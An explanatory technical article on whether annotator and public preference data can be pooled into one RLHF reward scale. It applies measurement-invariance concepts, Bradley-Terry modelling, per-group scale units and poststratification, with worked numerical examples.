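# Measurement invariance when annotator and public preferences are pooled into one reward scale

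## What is a reward scale, and whose preferences go into it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should indicate how strongly people favour that response. Developers of large language models fit reward models to human judgments and then use the rewards to train the language model itself, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments typically come from annotators, whom the developer recruits and instructs. But the developer usually wants the reward to represent a larger and more varied target population, such as a country's adults or everyone who uses the product. A developer with some data from both groups can pool them by fitting one reward scale to both. Whether pooling is legitimate depends on measurement invariance, which psychologists have long studied in tests and questionnaires.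 An instrument is measurement invariant if it relates to what it measures in the same way in every group.

### From comparisons to a reward

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Nobody can check a poem or tactful advice that way. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says preferences are for tasks like these, which have no right answer. He adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves, so developers ask people to choose between answers.

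*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Annotators first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Annotators then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reward model trained on every pair in each ranking, which meant six pairs for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, nearly everyone who trains on preferences still reduces them to pairs, with one response chosen and one rejected.

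What turns pairs into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores. If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73.1%. A two-point difference gives 88.1%, and equal scores give 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of choosing $A$ by about 2.72.

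Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from annotators' choices. For each pair, the developer computes the probability that the current rewards assign to the annotator's choice, and penalises the network by the negative logarithm of that probability. With a one-point gap, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not. If 73 annotators in 100 choose $A$, the total penalty is smallest when $A$ scores about one point higher. In practice, almost no pair gets 100 annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a response typically appears in a single comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it. The network therefore has to predict the score from features of the text, using what it has learned from thousands of comparisons of other responses.

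The developer then trains the language model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it stood before this stage. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution: the best new model multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4. If the gap is half a point, the factor is 2.7. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a larger gap still shifts the probabilities further, so the size of the gaps matters as well as their order. A correct ranking is enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the best one, but not for one who maximises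 the penalised reward. Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model need only rank responses correctly therefore holds in the first case but not the second.

Rafailov and colleagues' own method trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The issues below apply to it too, because it still uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with a reward implicit in the language model's probabilities.

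### What the latent scale fixes and what it leaves open

A reward is a response's position on a latent scale, which is a line that cannot be observed. Annotators choose between responses, and the fitting procedure places the responses on the line so that the distances between them account for those choices.

On this line, if $A$ stands one point above $B$ and $B$ one point above $C$, then $A$ must beat $C$ 88.1% of the time, even if no one has compared the two. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. The rule held on average for unrelated models but failed for closely related ones. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Votes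 between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the rule fails in the same way for reward models, because Arena gives each model one score across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores each answer to a given prompt. The hypothesis is plausible, since many training pairs consist of two samples from the same model.

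The scale has no natural zero. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of −7 and −8. In psychology, Bockenholt (2004) pointed out in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* that knowing people judge one item more positively than another doesn't tell us whether they find either attractive, so a response can win every comparison and still be bad. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best language model under the penalised objective. So if one answer about cooking scores 4 and one about tenancy law scores 2, comparisons made within each prompt provide no evidence that the cooking answer is better. OpenAI set the zero by convention, shifting the rewards of InstructGPT so that the answers its annotators had written averaged zero.

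The scale's unit also needs a convention, and this one depends more on assumptions about people. Sun and colleagues describe what a developer assumes when applying the Bradley-Terry model to annotators. Each response has a fixed true value; each annotator perceives that value plus a personal deviation and picks the response that then looks better; and the difference between an annotator's two deviations follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve of fixed width. That width sets the unit. If a second group saw the same true values but its members' deviations were spread twice as widely, fitting that group separately would give scores half as far apart. The assumptions also treat all differences between annotators as random noise around a common value, which is more plausible for 40 people working from one set of guidelines than for a whole country.

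### How annotators come to be annotators

Developers have coached annotators since the early applications of the method to text. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent the labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of one subset of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

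OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and selected them partly for their agreement with its researchers. In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues list four criteria: agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, agreement with the researchers' rankings of model responses, skill in writing answers to delicate prompts, and which topics and cultural groups candidates said they could identify sensitive speech for. The researchers used a soft cutoff of 75% for both kinds of agreement, and the final choice was subjective. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening.

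Screening annotators with a cutoff on agreement removes careless ones, who produce noise, but it also removes those whose preferences differ. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like plain error. If that is typical, screening for agreement discards many real preferences along with the mistakes.

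Guidelines then shape the judgments of those who remain. OpenAI told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data for InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so "better" meant different things in the two tasks. Even detailed guidelines leave gaps, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators fill them. For example, if a user feels tired and cannot concentrate, one response might list possible illnesses, another might recommend seeing a doctor, and a third might offer reassurance. An annotator who ranks accuracy above calming the user will choose differently from one who ranks them the other way, and the recorded choice does not show the reason.

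The InstructGPT annotators were also an unusual group. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. To check whether the results carried over to other annotators, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the annotators and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. New annotators from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at similar rates. These results suggest that the preferences carry over to other contractors, but they are little evidence about anyone else. OpenAI itself stated that the influences on the model's training did not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

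Less is known about current practice. Xu and colleagues, citing a 2025 analysis, write that major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Lambert notes that labs normally don't release their labelling instructions. InstructGPT therefore remains the best-documented example of a practice that may have changed a great deal since.

### What public input looks like

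To collect public input, a researcher first decides whom the data should represent, then draws a sample and records who the respondents are. Xu and colleagues recommend using methods from survey research: quotas for different parts of the population, several recruitment channels to reach people whom one channel would miss, and poststratification, which reweights each group's answers to match its share of the target population. The respondents are not trained in the developer's idea of a good answer, because the purpose is to learn their own.

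The public's answers also come in more forms than annotators' choices do. OpenAI's public survey on model behaviour and PRISM, a multicultural dataset of feedback on language models, are examples. If respondents rank responses, the researcher can split each ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly. A rating of a single response, such as four out of five, carries some information about whether the response is good, which comparisons lack, but one person's four may be another's three. Survey answers can be even harder to convert into rewards. Someone who agrees that an assistant should refer medical questions to a doctor has not judged any response, so a researcher must decide which responses are consistent with that opinion.

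The way preferences are collected also affects which responses people favour. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses. If annotators compared responses and the public rated them, a gap between the two groups could therefore come from the difference in procedure, even if their preferences were the same.

Companies can collect millions of votes from a product's own users as a substitute, but those voters select themselves. They may represent the users who like to vote, and that group is seldom the population of interest.

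### Why a developer would pool them

Annotators supply far more comparisons than a public survey would. The InstructGPT rankings covered 33,207 training prompts with six to 36 pairs each, or between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before ties were removed. A careful public sample of 1,000 people who each ranked four responses to five prompts would yield 30,000 pairs. Estimating what the population thinks of a response takes many people per prompt, and with 50 people per prompt the survey would cover only 100 prompts.

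A reward model must score responses to prompts that no one has judged, and 100 prompts give it little to learn from. The annotators' data cover a wider range of prompts but reflect the annotators' own preferences. Hiring a representative annotator workforce might solve both problems, but it would add cost, and paid people following guidelines may not judge as they would at home. Lambert lists whether workplace labels transfer to end users as an open question in the field. Pooling is appealing because the network can learn from the annotators' comparisons which features of a response matter, while the public's answers pull the resulting scores towards the target population.

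One condition for validly pooling annotator and public preferences is that the reward scale works the same way in both groups. If a one-point gap yields a 73.1% preference among annotators, it must yield 73.1% among the public too. If the public's choices respond only half as steeply to the same gap, the figure is 62.2%. Annotators may also have learned from their guidelines to reward hedged answers. In that case the two groups would disagree on hedged answers and agree on the rest, and rescaling could not remove the difference.

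The other assumption is that one dimension is enough. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the qualities that a reward model compresses into one number. One number can represent them all only if people trade them off in much the same way. Suppose annotators care mostly about accuracy and the public cares a good deal about warmth. Whether an accurate, cold response scores higher on the pooled scale than a warm, slightly vague one then depends on how much of the data each group supplied.

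## What must be the same in both groups for one scale to fit?

Psychologists faced this question when they gave one questionnaire to different populations. Suppose an extraversion test asks people in two countries to rate their agreement with "I enjoy large parties" from 1 to 5, and one country's average is higher. Its people may be more extraverted, or they may be equally extraverted but live where large parties, such as weddings, are common. In the second case, the item works differently in the two countries, and a total score that includes it will misstate how much they differ in extraversion.

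### Invariance in a psychological test

The formal definition comes from Meredith (1993), and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. Write $X$ for a person's answers, $\xi$ for the trait and $g$ for the person's group. The test is measurement invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level $y$ of the trait and every group, where $F$ is the distribution of answers. Once we know how extraverted someone is, their country tells us nothing more about how they will answer. The countries may still differ in how extraverted their people are.

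Similar averages in both groups are weak evidence of invariance. Sühr and colleagues give the example of language models that take a human personality test. In one reference sample, human averages on the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreeing lowers the score on some items and raises it on others, so a model that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle, even though its answers reflect no trait.

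The usual way to study invariance is the factor model, which describes the answer to item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the rise in the answer for each extra unit of the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Psychologists distinguish increasingly strict levels of invariance according to which parts of this equation the groups share:

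- Configural invariance means that the same traits lie behind the same items in both groups. As *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) notes, the item parameters may still differ.
- Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so one more unit of extraversion raises the answer by the same amount in both countries.
- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts.

Suppose the party item has a loading of 0.5 in both countries, but an intercept of 3.0 in the first and 3.4 in the second. Metric invariance holds, but scalar invariance fails. Equally extraverted people answer 0.4 points higher in the second country, and anyone comparing average answers would mistake this for a difference of 0.8 units in extraversion. Meredith's definition is stricter than scalar invariance because it also requires the noise to have the same distribution in both groups.

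### Translating the levels to comparisons

A psychological test uses items to place people on a scale. A reward model instead uses people's preferences to place responses on a scale, so the annotators and the public are two instruments measuring the same responses, like two thermometers in the same water. Comparisons can be used to measure either the options or the people choosing between them. For example, *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) describes a family of models, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, that use people's choices between options to estimate traits of the people.

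The change of roles makes invariance harder to satisfy. Two countries can differ in extraversion without any fault in the questionnaire, because each person has their own place on the scale. On a pooled reward scale, each response has one place for everybody. If 73% of annotators and 40% of the public prefer $A$ to $B$, the groups must differ as measuring instruments, because both judged the same two responses. Sincere differences in values count as instrument differences, just as misunderstandings do.

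The following translation of the three levels is a construction rather than an established result, although research on consumer choice supplies the condition on weights. Suppose that group $g$'s reward for response $A$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_g(x,A) = \sum_k w_{gk}\, f_k(x,A) + d_g(x,A)$$

where $f_k(x,A)$ is how much the response has of attribute $k$, such as accuracy or warmth, and $w_{gk}$ is the weight that the group gives to that attribute. The shift $d_g(x,A)$ is whatever the group likes or dislikes about this particular response beyond the listed attributes.

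The counterpart of configural invariance is that the same attributes matter to both groups. For metric invariance, the weights must also be proportional: one positive number $c$ must turn every annotator weight into the corresponding public weight. If annotators give accuracy a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1, the public may give them 1 and 0.5, with $c = 0.5$. Public weights of 1 and 1 break the condition, because the public would then give up more accuracy than annotators would for the same gain in warmth. For scalar invariance, no shifts may remain after this rescaling. When all three conditions hold,

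$$r_{\text{public}}(x,A) = c\, r_{\text{annotators}}(x,A) + b(x)$$

The term $b(x)$ is a constant that the public adds to every response to the prompt, and it cancels in any comparison:

$$[c\,r(x,A) + b(x)] - [c\,r(x,B) + b(x)] = c\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]$$

If the public distrusts medical advice from a chatbot and would score every answer to a medical question two points lower than annotators would, that difference would not change the public's choices between those answers.

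Meredith's definition, applied strictly, also requires $c = 1$, because otherwise the two groups choose $A$ with different probabilities. A value of $c$ other than 1 is less serious, because a developer who can estimate $c$ can convert one group's unit into the other's.

The proportionality condition comes from Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*. They wanted to combine data on what people buy with data on what people say they would buy, and they call two sources invariant if the weights on the shared attributes are proportional. On a graph with one source's weights along each axis, the points then fall on a straight line through the origin, and the slope of the line is $c$. Hensher and colleagues report more than a dozen tests of this condition, with few serious rejections. In one of them, Morikawa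 compared actual choices between rail and car for intercity trips in the Netherlands with preferences that people stated in a survey. The weights were proportional within sampling error, and the survey's weights were 0.27 times as large. The random part of the survey answers was therefore spread about 3.7 times as widely. (Hensher and colleagues describe this as a fourfold variance, but in a logit model the scale is the inverse of the standard deviation, so the variance would be nearly fourteen times as large.)

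This record is encouraging but may not carry over to reward models. Many of those tests compared ways of collecting preferences rather than trained and untrained judges. Travel options also have a short list of attributes, such as fare and journey time, while chatbot responses have no agreed list. Hensher and colleagues say that proportionality becomes harder to satisfy as attributes are added.

Their condition is also weaker than scalar invariance. It excludes the constants specific to each alternative, because these absorb the effects of omitted attributes, which can vary between sources. A developer has to include these constants because training acts on the whole reward of a response, so a shift that applies only to some responses will change which of them the language model produces.

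The two groups' weights can also be proportional because members of one group choose at random. Their weights are then all zero, and zero is proportional to anything. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated pairs of samples in which one sample had real preferences and the other chose at random. They warn that an analyst who lets the scale differ between samples could wrongly conclude that both share preferences. A $c$ close to zero is therefore little evidence of whether the public agrees with the annotators.

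### A worked example

Suppose many annotators and many members of the public judge the same three pairs of responses. The table gives each group's log-odds of preferring the response named first, with the percentage who chose it in brackets. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' scores.

| Pair | Annotators | Public | Public log-odds divided by annotators' |
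|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer against incomplete answer | 1.0 (73.1%) | 0.5 (62.2%) | 0.5 |
| Correct answer against wrong answer | 2.0 (88.1%) | 1.0 (73.1%) | 0.5 |
| Hedged answer against direct answer | 1.0 (73.1%) | −1.0 (26.9%) | −1.0 |

On completeness and correctness, the groups differ only in their scale unit. Halving the annotators' log-odds gives the public's exactly, so one set of scores fits both groups if each has its own unit. On hedging, the same conversion gives log-odds of 0.5 for the public, but the actual figure is −1.0. No positive unit can turn a preference for the hedged answer into a preference for the direct one. A negative unit would fit that pair but reverse the public's preferences for complete and correct answers.

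If a developer ignores the groups and fits one score difference to equal numbers of judgments from each, the hedged and direct answers get the same score. This suggests that people are indifferent between them, although nearly three quarters of each group have a preference and the two groups prefer opposite answers.

Which level of invariance fails depends on the list of attributes. If the list includes hedging, annotators give it a positive weight and the public a negative one, so the weights are not proportional. If the list omits hedging, the same votes appear as a shift of −1.5 against the hedged answer, which is the difference between −1.0 and the expected 0.5. Psychologists face a similar problem with differential item functioning (DIF), where people matched on a trait still answer an item differently depending on their group. An item may appear faulty because the matching leaves out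 another trait that affects the answers. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that when several traits affect the answers but the researcher matches people on a single variable, the interpretation of DIF depends on which variable is used.

### Where the scale unit comes from

A researcher cannot determine the unit of the reward scale from one group's choices. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, shows that the choice probabilities depend only on the product of the scale parameter and the attribute weights. A group with large weights and noisy choices can therefore have the same choice probabilities as a group with small weights and consistent choices. With two groups, a researcher can estimate the ratio of their scale parameters, but only by assuming that their underlying weights are the same.

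A scale can be flatter because people disagree with each other or because each person chooses inconsistently. If 73.1% of choices favour $A$, perhaps 73 people in 100 would always choose $A$ and the rest would always choose $B$, or perhaps each person would choose $A$ about 73% of the time. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from differences between annotators, but note that randomness in the comparison itself leads to the same formula. We cannot tell the two cases apart from data with only one vote per person.

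If the randomness comes from disagreement between people, how much they differ sets the scale's unit, so a more homogeneous pool has a steeper scale. Annotators who were screened for agreement and work from shared guidelines are likely to be more homogeneous than the public.

Screening will rarely change only the unit, however. Suppose 73 of 100 applicants prefer $A$, as do the developer's researchers. If screening removes two thirds of the applicants who disagree with the researchers, 73 of the remaining 82 prefer $A$, and the log-odds rise from 1.0 to 2.1 even though nobody has changed their mind. On a pair that splits the applicants evenly, the same rule raises the share agreeing with the researchers to 75%, and the log-odds go from 0 to 1.1. A change of unit would have left the log-odds at zero, so screening has also moved the responses relative to one another.

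Individual people's ratings also contain considerable randomness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in PRISM for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A public sample that answers quickly and without training could easily have a flatter scale for this reason, even if its members agree with annotators on what makes a response good.

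Economists disagree about how often such differences are only differences in noise. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues (2010) describe the view that much of the apparent variation in consumers' weights is a pure scale effect, where some people choose more randomly than others and all of their weights shrink together. But Davis and colleagues cite a warning by Hess and Rose that it may be impossible to separate differences in scale from differences in preferences, even with models that include both.

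Noisier raters may also give systematically higher or lower ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Part of this gap could come from the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, a developer who treats the public's answers as a noisier version of the annotators' would miss such a difference.

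### Comparing strength of preference between people

Votes record which response each person prefers, not how strongly, so a steeper scale does not mean that people care more. If 60 people slightly prefer $A$ and 40 strongly prefer $B$, the log-odds are 0.41 in favour of $A$. They would be the same if the 60 cared strongly and the 40 hardly at all.

Asking for ratings does not solve this, because people can use the same scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only the numbers from 0 to 10 and another only those from 90 to 100. They draw on Boutilier's (2003) proof that averaging makes sense if everyone agrees on which outcome is best and which is worst, and gives those two outcomes the same pair of values. In machine translation, a researcher might come close to meeting these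 conditions by showing each person a correct and an incorrect translation. The conditions fail in open-ended conversation because it has no single best answer.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested the standard practice of averaging ratings. Participants used a five-point scale to rate stories written by people or by versions of GPT-3 of different sizes. From earlier research, the researchers expected five differences in quality, such as a preference for each larger version over the next smaller one. The average ratings showed two of these differences, but all five appeared when participants instead estimated how often they would prefer one source of stories to another. The experiment shows that averaging can mislead in practice, although it does not isolate the effect of people using the scale differently, because five-point ratings have other faults.

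The same problem arises when a developer converts the public's unit into the annotators'. In the worked example, the conversion doubles the public's log-odds, so a 62–38 split among the public counts as much as a 73–27 split among annotators. If the public's scale is flatter because people answered in haste, doubling removes that effect, but if it is flatter because the public is really divided, doubling makes the public look more united than it is. The conversion does not establish that the two groups care equally in either case.

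*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats pooling as a social-choice assumption, meaning one about how to combine people's preferences into a collective preference. It argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on who is sampled, how their choices are modelled and which loss function the developer uses. The choice of unit matters even when both groups rank the responses identically, because training depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order of the responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

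### Different values or different readings

The votes on the hedged answer do not show why the groups disagree. Members of the public may value directness more than annotators do, or they may have interpreted the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

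Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam. One response explains how to appeal, and the other offers comfort. Most annotators say the explanation is more helpful, while most of the public say the comfort is. Both groups may have judged which response would do the user more good, and disagreed. Or the annotators may have taken "helpful" to mean informative, while the public took it to mean supportive. In that case, the two groups might agree completely on which response is more informative and on which is more supportive.

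Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may be appropriate when people differ in values, but that the question should be improved when people read it differently. If a developer treats a misreading as a difference in values, the reward model will learn a compromise for a disagreement that does not exist. The opposite mistake is to keep rewording the question until a real minority view disappears.

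Checking whether people answer consistently does not show how they understood the question. Asking it again a month later can catch people who answered at random, such as the person who gave one greeting three very different scores. But someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will choose the explanation both times, and someone who always reads it as "supportive" will choose the comfort both times, so both will pass. Two people who read the word the same way but have opposite values would also pass.

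Ghafouri and colleagues recommend DIF analysis, factor analysis across populations and interviews about how people understood the task. The statistical methods can identify the responses on which the groups differ, but on a reward scale they will flag differences in values as well as differences in how people interpret the question. Interviews give more direct evidence of the cause, as does an experiment that replaces "helpful" with "informative" for a random half of each group. If the gap between annotators and the public closes under the more specific wording, much of it probably came from different interpretations of "helpful". If the gap remains, a difference in values becomes more likely, though the groups could still disagree about what counts as informative.

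Values and readings are not always easy to separate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a concept like helpfulness contains trade-offs, which people weigh according to their values. Someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they think a person in trouble needs support. Annotators may also take their reading from their employer's guidelines, while members of the public have only their own understanding. Annotators can therefore apply their definition correctly and still measure something other than what the public means by "helpful".

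## How are the two sources joined on one scale?

A developer with many comparisons from annotators and a few from the public can combine them in several ways. The simplest treats the two groups as interchangeable. The others relax that assumption but require extra information, such as a record of who made each judgment or a set of responses that both groups judged.

### One fit to all the judgments

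The developer can put every comparison into one dataset and fit a single Bradley-Terry model. If $A_n$ is the response chosen in comparison $n$ and $B_n$ is the one rejected, the fitted reward minimises

$$-\sum_n \log \sigma\big(r(x_n,A_n) - r(x_n,B_n)\big)$$

This is the training penalty described earlier, summed over both groups, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raj (2026) notes in *PEBS* that the usual objective leaves out which annotator made each judgment. Every vote counts equally, so the group that supplies more votes has more influence.

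In the worked example above, 73.1% of annotators but only 26.9% of the public preferred the hedged answer to the direct one. With 9,000 votes from annotators and 1,000 from the public, 68.5% of all votes favour the hedged answer, and its fitted lead is 0.78 points. The lead would be 1.0 if fitted to the annotators' votes alone and −1.0 if fitted to the public's alone. The developer could bring the pooled lead to zero by counting each public vote nine times, or make it negative by counting each one more than nine times, but the votes don't show which weight is right.

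A developer who discards the group labels may be unable to recover the groups later. Suppose people compare three responses, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and every pair splits evenly. This could happen because half of them rank the responses $A$, $B$, $C$ and the other half rank them $C$, $B$, $A$, or because all six possible rankings are equally common. The pairwise totals are the same whether there are two opposed camps or none. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

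### A separate unit for each person or group

A less restrictive model lets some people's choices respond more steeply to the scores than others':

$$P(u \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = F\big(\gamma_u (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Everyone shares the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, but each person or group $u$ has its own scale unit $\gamma_u$. If $F$ is $\sigma$, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable steepness. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use it to combine annotators of different reliability. Votes determine only the product of a unit and a difference in scores, so they suggest a constraint such as an average $\gamma$ of 1. With two groups, it is simpler to set the annotators' $\gamma$ to 1, which makes the public's $\gamma$ the $c$ of the previous section.

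The developer needs to know who cast each vote and needs several votes from each person or group. With these data, Xie and colleagues prove, the estimated scores are more precise than those from a single-unit model if annotators differ in reliability and the model is otherwise correct. Precision improves because noisy voters get less weight. When two responses are close in score, the information in a vote is proportional to $\gamma^2$, so a vote from a group with $\gamma = 0.5$ carries a quarter as much information as an annotator's. This weighting is reasonable if the public answers carelessly. But if the public's scale is flatter because people really disagree, the public loses influence because it is divided, in addition to having fewer votes.

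Xie and colleagues are concerned with careless or inexpert judges. In one of their examples, couriers judge how hard a delivery route is, and the researchers attribute disagreement to expertise and assume that a true difficulty exists. These assumptions fit preferences between chatbot answers less well. If a developer fits this model to equal numbers of votes from each group on the three pairs in the worked example, the public's $\gamma$ is about a third instead of a half. The fitted model implies that 55% of the public prefer the hedged answer, when only 27% do. It also understates the public's preferences for complete and correct answers, because fitting lowers the public's unit to reduce the error on hedging.

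*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version in which the unit can be negative, for annotators who systematically choose the lower-scoring item. Reversing the sign of every score and every unit then leaves the predicted choices the same, so the developer must decide from other evidence which end of the scale is good. A negative unit also reverses all of a person's preferences at once, so it doesn't help with a public that disagrees only about hedging.

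Ratings call for an offset as well as a unit, because some people give higher numbers to everything. Raj models person $j$'s rating of response $i$ as

$$y_{ji} = a_j\, r_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

where $r_i$ is the score from a shared reward model, $a_j$ is the person's unit and $b_j$ is their offset. Fitting a separate line to a person's few ratings gives unreliable estimates. Raj therefore moves each estimate towards the population average, and gives the person's own estimate the weight

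$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the true variance between people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of person $j$'s estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the person's own estimate and the average.

On ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM, this method reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Separate lines without the adjustment gave 23.7. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3% because a rising straight line cannot change the order of two responses. Part of the improvement remained when Raj shuffled the rewards, so that part reflects people's average ratings, not how they respond to quality. The results also varied with the underlying language model, and when the reward model scored coherence, the method made predictions worse on two of three Llama-family models.

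*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistics, describes a broader limitation of such models, which summarise an annotator with one number that stays fixed across contexts. The public might choose as consistently as annotators between recipes but far less consistently between answers about tenancy law.

### A shared score with group adjustments

The next step is to let groups disagree about particular options. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, do this in HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to pairs of language models and chose the better one. Each language model $i$ has a shared score $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u_i$ for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. For a given participant, the three relevant adjustments add up to

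$$\Delta_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

and the advantage of language model $i$ over $j$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three adjustments on the same scale as that of one. Participants could also declare a tie, so there are three probabilities:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

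A larger $\nu$ means more ties. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.25$, $i$ wins 65.8% of comparisons, $j$ wins 24.2%, and 10.0% are ties. Among the decisive votes, $i$ gets 73.1%, which requires a full point in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The units therefore differ by a factor of two, so anyone combining HUMAINE scores with ordinary rewards would have to convert them.

The adjustments for each type of group average zero. The model estimates them by partial pooling, which moves estimates towards the shared score when there is little evidence for them. The size of the adjustments depends on a parameter whose prior mean is one twelfth of a point, so the model estimates large differences between groups only if the data strongly support them.

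Once they have the adjustments, Petrova and colleagues poststratify. They average the adjustments using each group's census share $w_g$:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_{\text{age, ethnicity, politics}} \; \sum_g w_g\, u_{i,g}$$

Suppose a language model has a shared score of 0.20 and age adjustments of 0.30 for the young, 0 for the middle-aged and −0.30 for the old. If these groups are 25%, 35% and 40% of the population, the weighted average adjustment is −0.045. Dividing this by $\sqrt{3}$ gives −0.026, and adding the result to the shared score gives a population score of 0.17.

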